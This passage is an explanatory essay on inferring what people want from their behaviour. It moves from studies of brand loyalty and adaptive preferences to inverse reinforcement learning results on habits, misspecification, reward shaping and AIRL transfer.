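Suppose the leading brand has a 40% share in a mover's birth state and a 70% share in her new one. Soon after the move, she buys it about 58% of the time, so 60% of the gap has closed (a relative share of 0.6). Half of the remaining gap closes over the next 25 years, which brings her to 64%. Even 50 years after a move, the difference between movers and lifelong residents is still statistically significant.

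Bronnenberg and colleagues explain the slow part with a model of habit formation:

chance of buying the leading brand = 0.62 × pull of the current market + 0.38 × stock of past purchases

The stock is a weighted average of the person's earlier shares. Each year's weight shrinks by 2.6% a year, so a year of shopping loses half its influence in about 26 years. Moving changes the first term at once. Each year in the new state then adds a year of different shopping to the stock, which matters more if the stock is small. With these estimates, the remaining gap shrinks by about 11% between the first and second year for someone who moved at 5, but by only 3% for someone who moved at 30. People who moved after 25 still converged on their new neighbours, which counts against the idea that childhood fixes brand preferences for good.

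All of this assumes that movers started out with the same tastes as the people they left behind. If their tastes had always been somewhere between those of the two states, they would score between 0 and 1 without any influence from the past. In one of two tests of this assumption, Bronnenberg and colleagues used purchase records from before the move for 115 people who had moved within the past year. Their average relative share before moving was 0.09, not significantly different from zero. But the sample is small and the confidence interval reaches 0.21, so movers might already have been a fifth of the way to their new neighbours' tastes.

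The other test used 52 pairs of brands introduced in 1955 or later. People who left their birth state before either brand in a pair was on sale can't have got used to the local favourite there. If movers are simply a different kind of person, they should still choose between the two brands differently from their new neighbours. On average they didn't, whereas people who moved after the brands appeared showed the usual slow convergence. This is better evidence that experience was responsible.

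The study also assumes that today's market shares are a fair guide to those that movers grew up with. Newspaper surveys from 1948 to 1968 covered 27 of the categories. Individual shares had changed a lot since then, but not in any consistent direction.

### What a lasting taste might be

The data don't show that the brand preferences that survive a move are what the shopper really values. Bronnenberg and colleagues use "brand preference" as shorthand for willingness to pay, which may reflect beliefs about quality as well as taste. They find that a shopper's past affects her choices more in categories that are heavily advertised, and in those that people consume in company from a labelled package, such as beer. They also say that they cannot fully separate habit from learning, advertising and the influence of other people. A woman who still buys her home state's margarine after twenty years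 may do so without thinking, or because she believes it is purer, or because she loves that it tastes of home. She has a terminal preference for it only in the last case. Earlier studies that they cite found that people often couldn't pick out their favourite brand in a blind tasting, which makes it less likely that flavour explains much of the loyalty.

A lasting taste may also have begun as a means. Allport (1937) argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* that a motive can outlive its original purpose. His best-known example is a sailor who comes to love the sea while earning his living on it. Years later he is a wealthy banker, but he still longs for the sea. Similarly, a good craftsman keeps up his standards even when his income and other people's praise no longer depend on them. Allport called such motives functionally autonomous and considered them part of ordinary adult life.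 He thought it a mistake to explain an adult's interests by whatever first gave rise to them.

The way the banker pursues what he wants should distinguish him from someone with an old habit, though the two look alike at first. Wood and colleagues point out that a goal can usually be met in several ways, whereas a habit is a particular action. A man who wants to be at sea might buy a boat, rent a cottage on the coast or take a job with a shipping firm, all of them new to him. Someone with only a habit would repeat the old actions when he came across the old cues. So finding new means to the same thing is better evidence of a terminal preference than continuing to do what one did before.

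Records of which of two brands people bought can't show whether they wanted that brand or chose it out of habit. A 2010 study by Atkin, which Bronnenberg and colleagues also cite, gives slightly better evidence. Atkin found that migrants within India pay higher prices to eat the foods of their home state. This suggests that they want those foods, although habitual shoppers may also pay more without noticing.

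If Allport is right, people acquire terminal preferences throughout their lives, often from things they once did for another reason. If a learner dismissed the banker's love of the sea as a means because he first went to sea for wages, it would misjudge what he wants now.

The American pragmatist John Dewey doubted that people have fixed ends at all. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) and *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that what we call an end is an "end-in-view", a provisional plan for dealing with a present difficulty. We revise it as we learn what achieving it would involve, and once achieved, it becomes a means to something further. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic tale of villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down more houses whenever they want pork. Dewey thought their mistake was to value the pork apart from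 what it takes to get it.

The story doesn't prove that much. The villagers could have a constant liking for both pork and houses, and be bad at weighing one against the other. Dewey's point about revision is harder to answer. The transfer students' intentions to exercise changed a great deal in two months. Their ends might have changed, or they might still have wanted to be healthy but had less time. We can't tell which from their answers, because the questionnaire covered what they intended to do but not why.

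### Wanting what is available

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster described a more troubling way for surroundings to shape wants. In the fable that gives the book its title, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people stop wanting what they can't have without choosing or noticing the change. He distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to be content with less, and from learning. Someone who has tried two ways of life and learned which is better should keep that opinion when her options change again. If she prefers the city or the country depending on where she has to live, she has only adapted.

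By this standard, the London commuters who switched had learned something, because they kept using the new route once the old one was available again. The grocery shoppers are harder to judge. After several decades they preferred much the same brands as their neighbours, but the study compares only the state where they were born with the state where they live now. To apply Elster's test, we would have to see what they bought after moving back.

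In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen wrote about people who have got used to deprivation. He discussed a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, but only a few per cent of them described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers. Sen concluded that we can't measure how well off people are by how satisfied they say they are, since those with the least may have learned not to complain.

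The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the argument in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She described women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They weren't angry about this until they learned about their situation through a government programme, and then they began to demand better. Nussbaum didn't take their earlier silence as evidence that they didn't value clean water. She proposed that governments should secure a list of basic capabilities for everyone, including health, education and control over one's surroundings, whether or not people ask for them.

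Critics reply that this is paternalistic. Circumstances shape everyone's preferences, including those of philosophers, and someone has to decide which ones to disregard. In practice, suspicion tends to fall on the wishes of people who are poor, female or foreign. Uma Narayan argued along these lines in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), using the example of Pirzada women in Delhi who veil and live in partial seclusion. The women complain about the discomfort and about missing out on education, but they also value the standing that veiling gives them in their community and know what they would lose by stopping. Narayan sees them as bargaining under constraints, with a fair idea of what they are giving up. An outsider who concluded that these women had adapted their preferences to their circumstances would have mistaken a means for something they want for its own sake, and might then take away their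 best option.

Nussbaum answers that governments should provide opportunities and leave people free to decline them. Someone with plenty of food may choose to fast, which is very different from starving. This avoids overriding anyone's choices, though someone must still decide which opportunities matter enough to provide.

A change of surroundings is also a way to find out what people want, because it shows what they do with new options. If the Pirzada women could stop veiling without losing their standing, and most of them then stopped, we would have good reason to think they had veiled mainly as a means. If they continued, the reason would be less clear, because they might value veiling for its own sake, do it from habit, or not yet believe it was safe to stop. The shoppers took about 25 years to close half of the gap that remained after they moved, so an observer who checked after a few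 months could easily mistake a slow adjustment for a settled preference.

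## Inferring what people want when they act partly from habit

When a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it has come to dislike after getting ill, the experimenter concludes that it is acting from habit. She rules out the possibility that the rat plans perfectly and likes being ill because she assumes that rats don't like illness. A program that learns preferences from behaviour can make such an assumption only if someone builds it in. Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods assume that people choose the best option, or at least choose better options more often. This is wrong for someone who keeps up a habit after it has stopped serving her. One remedy would be to let the program infer from the data both what a person wants and how she goes about getting it.

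Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle both.

### Planners and rewards

They divide the explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including her biases, habits and mistakes:

planner(reward) = policy

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing. Even then, for any policy and any reward, there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy. This is proved by the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy.

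Suppose the commuter wants to be at the office but is so used to the bridge that she takes it even after the roads have been swapped. The first row of this table gives the sensible explanation, but the other three rows fit her behaviour equally well.

| How she chooses | What she wants | How to help her after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats her usual route | Being at the office: 1 | Steer her to the tunnel |
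| Always picks the action with the highest reward | Taking the bridge: 1, anything else: 0 | Leave her on the bridge |
| Takes the bridge whatever she wants | Nothing: 0 for everything | It makes no difference |
| Always picks the action with the lowest reward | Taking the bridge: −1, anything else: 0 | Keep her off the bridge |

Testing her in new situations doesn't remove these alternatives. If she had taken the tunnel after the swap, we could have explained that with a reward of 1 for the bridge on ordinary mornings and 1 for the tunnel on swapped ones. We could learn from the road swap and the scaffolding earlier only because we had allowed the commuter just three motives and assumed that she acts sensibly on the first two. Perfectly rational agents also leave some ambiguity about their rewards. Watching them under enough different dynamics removes the part that matters, but similar observations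 may not be enough when we don't know the agent's planner.

A helper can't avoid the problem by hedging. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever the helper does, there is some possible reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could lose.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that writes them out. Suppose the simplest pair that fits the commuter takes 1,000 lines. One more line applies the planner to the reward to produce her policy. A few more lines turn the policy into one of the odd explanations, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. Each odd explanation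 therefore takes perhaps 1,010 lines at most, which is close to the minimum.

The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much they will pay for something. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and may change their minds when someone argues with them. These are reasons to expect a long explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove that it must be long, and they call the claim a conjecture.

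Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity fails to pick out the sensible explanation. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward gives a program that is hardly any longer and produces exactly the same behaviour. Under this explanation, the commuter wants to be anywhere but the office and reliably acts against her own wishes. A helper that believed this would try to keep her away from work.

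Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the odd explanations. Requiring only the reward or only the planner to be simple doesn't exclude them either, since an agent that wants nothing has the simplest possible reward, and "pick the highest number" is about as simple as a planner can be. The argument does depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was a single symbol, but they would have to know the explanation first.

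They conclude that a learner needs assumptions that observation can't supply, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may be in love with Bob, believe from his manner that he has the better hand, and want him to win. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

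If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This would help only if we knew what the variables stood for, which is much harder to find out in a human brain. We could also watch her play when she knew Bob's hand. If Alice were human, that would usually show what she wanted, but only because we already assume a lot about how people pursue money and love.

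### What the remedies assume

One way to supply the missing assumptions is to write the planner by hand. Evans and colleagues' program allowed for false beliefs and also modeled temptation, using hyperbolic discounting. In this model, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience.

Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 6 to Alice and lunch at the vegetarian cafe is worth 10. When she sets out, the donut shop is four steps away and the cafe six, so the donut counts for 6/5 = 1.2 and the lunch for 10/7, about 1.4, and she heads for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, the donut counts for its full 6 and the lunch, still two steps away, for only 3.3, so she goes in. An observer who assumed that she chose what she liked best, apart from some random error, would conclude that she preferred donuts.

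In one test, a figure took three walks, eating at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once. The program estimated a 59% probability that the figure preferred the cafe, whereas a version that didn't account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 people, and 54% of them also said that the figure preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split. Because the figure was a drawing with no real preferences, agreement with human judges shows only that the program's assumptions are similar to theirs.

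A list of biases can also be incomplete. The program by Evans and colleagues doesn't include habits, so if a woman stopped for a donut every day out of habit, it could only model this as temptation, fondness, ignorance or chance. Habits could be added, but a researcher would first have to decide how they work, and psychologists disagree about whether habits store values at all.

Knowing which biases people have may not be enough to infer what they want. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that the behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically doesn't reveal enough about their reward for an observer to work out what would be best for them. But a known bias can sometimes be informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent near a hole moves away from it whichever of two rewards is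 larger. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer can tell which reward is larger.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data instead. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. A program that modeled only impatience would have the wrong bias, and might mistake the late nights for an end rather than a means. It might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

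To get around the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also assume either that the person is close to rational or that the program is given her preferences for some of the tasks. They tested this on simulated agents moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were rational, and others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each kind also had a version that chose partly at random. A neural network learned to imitate how the agents planned and then inferred what they wanted.

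When Shah and colleagues used the inferred rewards to plan, they collected on average 86% of the available reward if they had learned the agents' bias with the near-rational assumption, and 90% if they had learned it with some known rewards. With the same kind of network, they collected 67% by assuming the agents were perfectly rational and 80% by assuming they were rational apart from random error, so learning the bias helped. But a neural network plans only approximately. For every agent that did not choose at random, an exact planner based on the wrong assumption of perfect rationality did better than the networks that learned the bias. For most of the random agents it did worse, sometimes disastrously.

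They also tried leaving out the near-rational assumption, so that the network learned the planner and the reward together from scratch. The results for a perfectly rational agent show what Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means in practice:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly on new grids | Share of available reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Network, learning from scratch | 72% | 3% |
| Network, starting from a rational planner | 64% | 89% |
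| Exact rational planner | 26% | 98% |

The network that best predicted the agent's moves learned almost nothing useful about what the agent wanted. Prediction accuracy is only a rough measure here, because many squares have several equally good moves. Even so, picking the method with the most accurate predictions would have meant picking the one that was worst at inferring what the agent wanted.

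Habits are a difficult case for the assumption that people plan the same way across similar tasks. The cinema-goers' popcorn habit, for example, disappeared in a meeting room. If the cues around a person change how she plans, what a program learns about her planning in one place may be wrong in another. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong, since people may have rules of thumb for particular kinds of task.

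*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the person may choose badly at first but improves, as someone who has just moved to a new town might. In one version of this assumption, her average loss compared with the best fixed way of behaving shrinks towards zero. In the other, her choices approach those of a rational person who makes random errors. The paper proves that some methods of inferring her reward then come with guarantees, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible. A habit that never adjusts to new circumstances would break both versions.

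A person's values may also be evidence about her other values. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that we are confident that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, even if he has never met one. We infer this from his wish to stay healthy. In de Font-Reaulx's main example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. An IRL program might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. He proposes to separate the two kinds of value:

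value of an outcome = its intrinsic value + the difference it makes to other things she values

Suppose Miriam thinks that vaccination cuts her risk of flu from 30% to 10%, and having flu is 10 units worse for her than not having it. Vaccination is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to her, though it has no intrinsic value. If flu disappeared, vaccination would be worth nothing to her, but a learner that had stored only its earlier value of 2 would keep booking vaccinations.

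A learner that separated the two kinds of value could infer something about what people would want in situations nobody has been in yet. But the theorem still applies to the proposal, which assumes that Miriam's values fit together rationally, given what she believes, and that the learner has a fair idea of her beliefs. If she gets the injection every October out of habit, the learner can't infer from it that she wants to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a helper should do when a value rests on a mistake, as with a man who smokes because he thinks it harmless.

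### How people tell habits from plans

People often agree when they explain each other's behaviour, so they must share some assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) investigated whether these assumptions include a theory of habit in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*.

In the first experiment, conducted online, 264 adults watched a figure on a map take the shortest way home from work either twice or eight times. Then a shortcut opened. Most participants expected the figure to take it, though somewhat fewer did after eight trips (86%) than after two (94%). The experimenters then revealed that the figure had kept to the old route and asked participants why. Participants mentioned habit or routine in 57% of explanations after eight trips and 43% after two.

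Real people probably act from habit more than that. Gershman and colleagues cite studies of virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most people overlooked half of the new shortcuts.

The effect of repetition also depended on whether the experimenters mentioned habit. They told 51 people that a commuter called Bob might miss the shortcut out of habit, and asked how likely this was after anything from 5 to 100 days. The estimates rose with the number of days and levelled off at around 50%. When 33 others answered the same question without the mention of habit, the number of days made no significant difference to their estimates.

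A second story produced much stronger results. A man starting a new job learns that his office door will jam if he turns the knob anticlockwise. People predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 if his doorknobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned anticlockwise. Many therefore expected him to turn the knob the wrong way despite the warning. If he was used to turning knobs anticlockwise, the average was 33 when he was in a hurry and 64 when he hesitated first. People also expected more mistakes when his mind was on a meeting with his boss.

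Other participants read that he had turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague for the day. If his doors at home opened that way, 32 of 41 attributed the mistake to habit, and only one thought he had meant to trap the colleague. If they opened the other way, 27 called it an accident and five thought it was deliberate. People also blamed him less if he had the habit.

All of these participants explained the same turn of a knob by using what they knew about the man's past and assuming that new employees rarely want to imprison their colleagues. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they had assumptions about both the planner and the reward. An IRL program given only the turn of the knob would lack both kinds of assumption. It could be given some of the same clues, such as how often a person has done something before, how fast they act and whether they are distracted. Laboratory studies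 link each of these to habitual control.

The experiments don't show whether people's judgements are accurate, because Gershman and colleagues had no measure of how often a real commuter would miss the shortcut or a real employee would jam the door. They suspect that people overestimate how often others plan rather than act from habit. If they are right, a program that learned to interpret behaviour from human judges would make the same mistake.

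### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of how people choose, so it matters how much damage a small error can do. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the damage depends on the model. If a program assumes that people always choose the best option, any deviation from that behavior can lead it to infer the wrong reward.

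Under the less strict and more common model of noisy choice, the program will infer a reward that leads to the right behaviour in the setting where it observed the person, as long as the action she takes most often in each situation is the best one for her. A habit meets this condition while it still gets her what she wants. Once the roads have been swapped, a commuter who wants to get to the office but takes the bridge most mornings no longer meets it, and the program will infer that she wants to go to the bridge.

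Neither model is robust to errors about how much a person discounts the future or about the dynamics. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they had supposed in 2022. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they are opposites. However small the error in the discount rate, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, which they consider very far.

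A small error can do this because many rewards fit the same behaviour, and some of them contain huge numbers that are supposed to cancel out. Suppose a program assumes the commuter values a reward one step away at 95% of its full worth. It might infer that she gains 950 by stepping onto the bridge and loses 1,000 by stepping off it one step later. At 95%, that loss counts as 950 when she steps on, so the two cancel and don't affect her choices. If she actually values the next step at 94%, the loss counts as only 940, and she appears to gain 10 every time she goes onto the bridge, far more than the 1 she gets from being at the office.

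Errors about the dynamics can be just as harmful. These include errors about what people believe, since people act on their beliefs about the world. An example is being wrong about whether the commuter has heard that the roads have been swapped.

Small errors in the record of what someone did can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose both roads lead to the office and the commuter likes the bridge better by 0.01. Under the noisy-choice model with α = 5, she takes the bridge on about 51% of mornings. If she likes the tunnel better by the same amount, she takes the bridge on about 49%. An observer who is off by two or three percentage points could get her preference backwards. This mistake would hardly matter to her, since she is almost indifferent, but the distance measure does not depend on how strong her preference is, so the two rewards count as opposites.

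If the program is wrong about α, which measures how randomly people choose, the error is harmless in theory because the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly.

These worst-case results show that a nearly correct model can produce a badly wrong reward, but not that it usually will. A program that considered only certain kinds of reward might never arrive at numbers like 950 and 1,000, but whoever restricted it would have to be sure they hadn't excluded the true reward. In practice, better models do seem to help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) that tested many models of human bias. Wrong models sometimes led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

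## Rewards learned in one maze and used in another

Even an observer who knows exactly how the commuter makes her choices can learn a reward that fits everything she does in one town but would lead to wrong turns when the streets change. The problem comes from shaping, a technique that engineers developed to help machines learn faster.

### Bonuses that cancel out

A machine that gets a reward only at the end of a long task may take a long time to find it. Engineers often add bonuses for progress along the way, but a poorly chosen bonus changes what the machine learns to do. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated cyclist that earned bonuses for heading towards its goal. It learned to ride in circles because it was not penalized for heading away.

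The slides discuss a paper of the same name. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Give every state a number, called its potential, and change the reward for each step like this:

shaped reward = reward + γ × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

The discount, γ, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. When the agent enters a state, it gains γ times that state's potential. When it leaves one step later, it loses the full potential, but the delay multiplies that loss by γ, so the two cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and nothing the agent does next can change it. The bonuses therefore change every plan's total by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best, and a cyclist given such bonuses would gain nothing from them by riding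 in circles.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that unless one knows something about the dynamics, the only changes to a reward guaranteed to leave the best behaviour the same are shaping it with a potential and multiplying all of it by a positive number. The freedom to choose any potential is useful to an engineer, but it is a problem for an observer, because every shaped version of the commuter's true reward explains her behaviour equally well.

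### Swapping the turnings

Suppose the commuter's discount is 0.9, she gets a reward of 1 on reaching the office, and setting out takes no effort. From her front door, turning left leads to the bridge and then the office, and turning right leads to the dead-end tunnel. The office is two steps away, so turning left is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, while turning right is worth 0.

An observer might instead infer a shaped reward, with a potential of 1 on the bridge and 0 everywhere else. Turning left then brings a bonus of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and walking on from the bridge brings a penalty of 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The total for turning left is 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, as before.

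Now suppose the observer records these rewards by state and action, with 0.9 for turning left at the front door and −1 for walking on from the bridge. Then the council rebuilds the junction so that left leads to the tunnel and right leads to the bridge. Unlike in the earlier test, the bridge still leads to the office.

| | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Old junction, true reward | 0.81 | 0 |
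| Old junction, shaped reward | 0.81 | 0 |
| New junction, true reward | 0 | 0.81 |
| New junction, shaped reward | 0.9 | −0.09 |

Under the shaped reward, turning left still earns the bonus of 0.9, though it no longer leads to the bridge. Turning right earns no bonus and still incurs the penalty for leaving the bridge, so it is worth 0 − 0.9 + 0.81 = −0.09. A helper that relied on this reward would send the commuter into the tunnel every morning.

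The observer's mistake was to work out the bonus from the old street plan and then record it under an action. The potential itself did no harm here. If the observer had recorded the bonus as a reward for arriving at the bridge, it would have moved with the bridge to the right-hand turning, and the two turnings would have been worth 0 and 0.81.

### A reward with its shaping removed

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method, known as AIRL, to keep shaping out of the learned reward. It trains two programs against each other. One is a policy that tries to behave like the expert who gave the demonstrations. The other, the discriminator, looks at single steps from both and estimates how likely each step is to be the expert's:

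probability that the step is the expert's = e^f / (e^f + π)

Here π is the probability that the policy takes that action in that state, and f is a score that the discriminator learns. In each round, the policy produces new behaviour, the discriminator adjusts f to distinguish it from the expert's, and the policy then trains on a reward of f − log π.

Suppose e^f is 0.6 for some action and the policy takes that action with probability 0.2. The discriminator then estimates a 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75% chance that the step came from the expert. The policy's reward for the action is log 3, or about 1.1, so it learns to take the action more often. When its probability of taking the action reaches 0.6, the discriminator's estimate is 50% and the reward is 0. If training succeeds everywhere, the discriminator's estimate is always 50%, and e^f equals the expert's probability of taking each action.

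This is a good way to imitate someone, but f is a poor record of what she wants. It measures each action's advantage, which is how the action compares with what the expert usually does in that state. Leaving aside random choice, the commuter's advantage is 0 for turning left and −0.81 for turning right. These advantages are a shaped reward whose potential is the value function, and if she followed them after the change to the junction, she would keep turning left.

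Fu and colleagues therefore split the score into two parts:

f = g(state) + γ × h(next state) − h(state)

The first part, g, is the reward they want to keep, and they let it depend only on the state. The second, h, has the form of a shaping term. They proved that under certain conditions g ends up as the true reward and h as the value function, each give or take a constant. For the commuter, again ignoring random choice, g would be 1 at the office and 0 elsewhere, while h would be 0.81 at home, 0.9 on the bridge and 1 at the office. The bridge's value as a means would appear only in h, which the observer can discard before using g in another town.

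### Why she needs to be able to stop on the bridge

Restricting the reward to states is not enough on its own. If the commuter can't stop once she is on the bridge, a reward of 0.9 for being there fits her behaviour as well as a reward of 1 for being at the office.

To exclude such cases, Fu and colleagues require that the dynamics link every state to every other. Two states are linked if the agent can reach each of them in one step from the same state. Links also form chains, so if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is linked to C. In the commuter's town, the bridge and the tunnel are linked, because she can reach each of them from home. The office isn't linked to anything, because she can reach it only from the bridge, and the bridge leads nowhere else.

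If she can also stay where she is, all the states are linked. From the bridge she can reach the bridge or the office, and from home she can reach home, the bridge or the tunnel. Someone who wanted to be on the bridge for its own sake would stay there. If she walks straight on, the observer has evidence that she doesn't value the bridge for its own sake. Her walking on would not be evidence of this if she had been unable to stop.

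The first of two theorems in the paper assumes that this condition holds and that the true reward depends only on the state. A learned reward that also depends only on the state and reproduces the expert's behaviour then differs from the true one by at most a constant, so it leads to the best policy under any dynamics. The proof starts from the fact that two rewards that produce the same behaviour differ by a shaping term. Neither reward depends on the action, so the shaping term can't either, and all the states the expert could reach next from a given state must have the same potential. The links between states extend this to every state, so the shaping term changes every reward by the same amount.

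Reproducing the behaviour here means matching the probability of every action, including mistakes, under the noisy-choice model. The observer relies on the commuter's occasional wrong turnings to learn how much better the right ones are. If she takes the bridge partly from habit, those probabilities are misleading.

The second theorem states the converse, that a reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is too strong as worded, because by the 1999 result a shaping term that depends on the next state the agent actually reaches is also safe under any dynamics. In the proof's example, which is much like the rebuilt junction, rewards recorded by action lead an agent to the right place until two actions swap their effects, and then it collects penalties forever. The example shows that recording rewards by action is dangerous, but not that every safe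 reward depends only on the state.

### The moved wall and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested the method on simulated experts trained on a known reward, which they hid from the learner. They began with small random worlds of 16 states and four actions, with a reward in only one state. The version whose learned reward could depend only on the state recovered the true reward. When they changed the dynamics, this version led to the best possible behaviour, whereas a version whose reward could also depend on actions did only slightly better than choosing at random.

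The next test was a maze in which a moving point had to reach a goal. In training, a wall forced the point to go round on the left. In the test, the goal stayed where it was, but the wall had moved, so the point had to go round on the right. The old route now led into the wall, but a learner that had picked up the goal could find a new one. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. A policy copied from the demonstrations scored −29.9 on average, and an older adversarial method, which judges whole journeys instead of single steps, scored about −41.

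In the third test, the researchers kept the task the same but changed the body. After a simulated four-legged "ant" had learned to run forwards, they shrank and disabled its two front legs. They then trained a new policy for the damaged ant on each learned reward, and compared the results with those from the true reward and the copied policy.

| What the damaged ant used | Average score over five runs |
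|---|---|
| Policy copied from the healthy ant | −58.8 |
| Older adversarial method, reward from states and actions | −44.8 |
| Older adversarial method, reward from states only | −43.4 |
| AIRL, reward from states only | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

With the state-only AIRL reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the healthy ant had run sideways. No demonstration contained this movement, so the ant can't have copied it. But it scored only about 41% as much as an ant trained on the true reward, so the learned reward was either fairly inaccurate or harder to learn from. The older method failed even with a state-only reward. Fu and colleagues note that it had trouble with the original tasks too, so its failure here is weak evidence about transfer.

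Restricting AIRL to rewards that depend only on the state can also make imitation worse. On a simulated runner called the half-cheetah, in its original setting, the unrestricted version scored 1,839.8, slightly more than the expert, while the state-only version scored 891.9. The difference was much smaller on three other tasks.

### Preferences about actions

A state-only reward can't represent a preference about actions themselves. For example, someone may refuse to lie even when the lie would leave everyone in the same position. Or a woman may cycle to work because she enjoys pedalling. A learner that considers only states would have to explain her route by the places along it, and might conclude that she loves the canal path. If the path closed, it might offer to drive her to another canal, which would deprive her of the pedalling she enjoys.

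One remedy is to describe the states in more detail, so that arriving by bicycle and arriving by car count as different states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that a modeller can always rewrite a richer reward this way, but that an observer may have no data about the extra states. An observer who leaves them out assumes that the person doesn't care about the difference, and demonstrations from a single setting may not show whether this is true.

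### Does a different condition work better?

Other researchers who used AIRL often found that its rewards transferred poorly, and some blamed the linkage condition for being too idealised. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing it with a condition on a table that has a row and a column for each state. Each entry is the chance of moving from the row's state to the column's state under the best policy. After 1 is subtracted from every diagonal entry, the table's rank (the number of linearly independent rows) must be one less than the number of states. They argue that for discounts close to 1, AIRL can then recover the true reward up to a constant.

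They support this with a world of three states. From the middle state, the agent moves to either end or stays put, each with probability one third, and it can never leave an end. All three states are linked, because the agent can reach them all from the middle, but the rank is 1 instead of 2. If chance decides where the agent goes, this is a sound objection to the linkage condition, because a person's choices can't reveal which end she prefers if she has no say in where she ends up. Fu and colleagues overlook this in their proof, where they treat the states that one action might lead to at random as if the person could choose between them.

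But the new condition doesn't guarantee transfer either. If there are two rooms, each with two buttons that both send a person to the other room, her behaviour can't reveal which room she likes, yet the rank is 1, as the condition requires. If someone rewired a button to let her stay, a learner that had guessed the wrong room would keep her in it. The argument for the condition fails because it solves the equations with the difference between the learned and true rewards set to zero, which is nearly what it was supposed to prove. The linkage condition gives the right answer here, because neither room is linked to the other.

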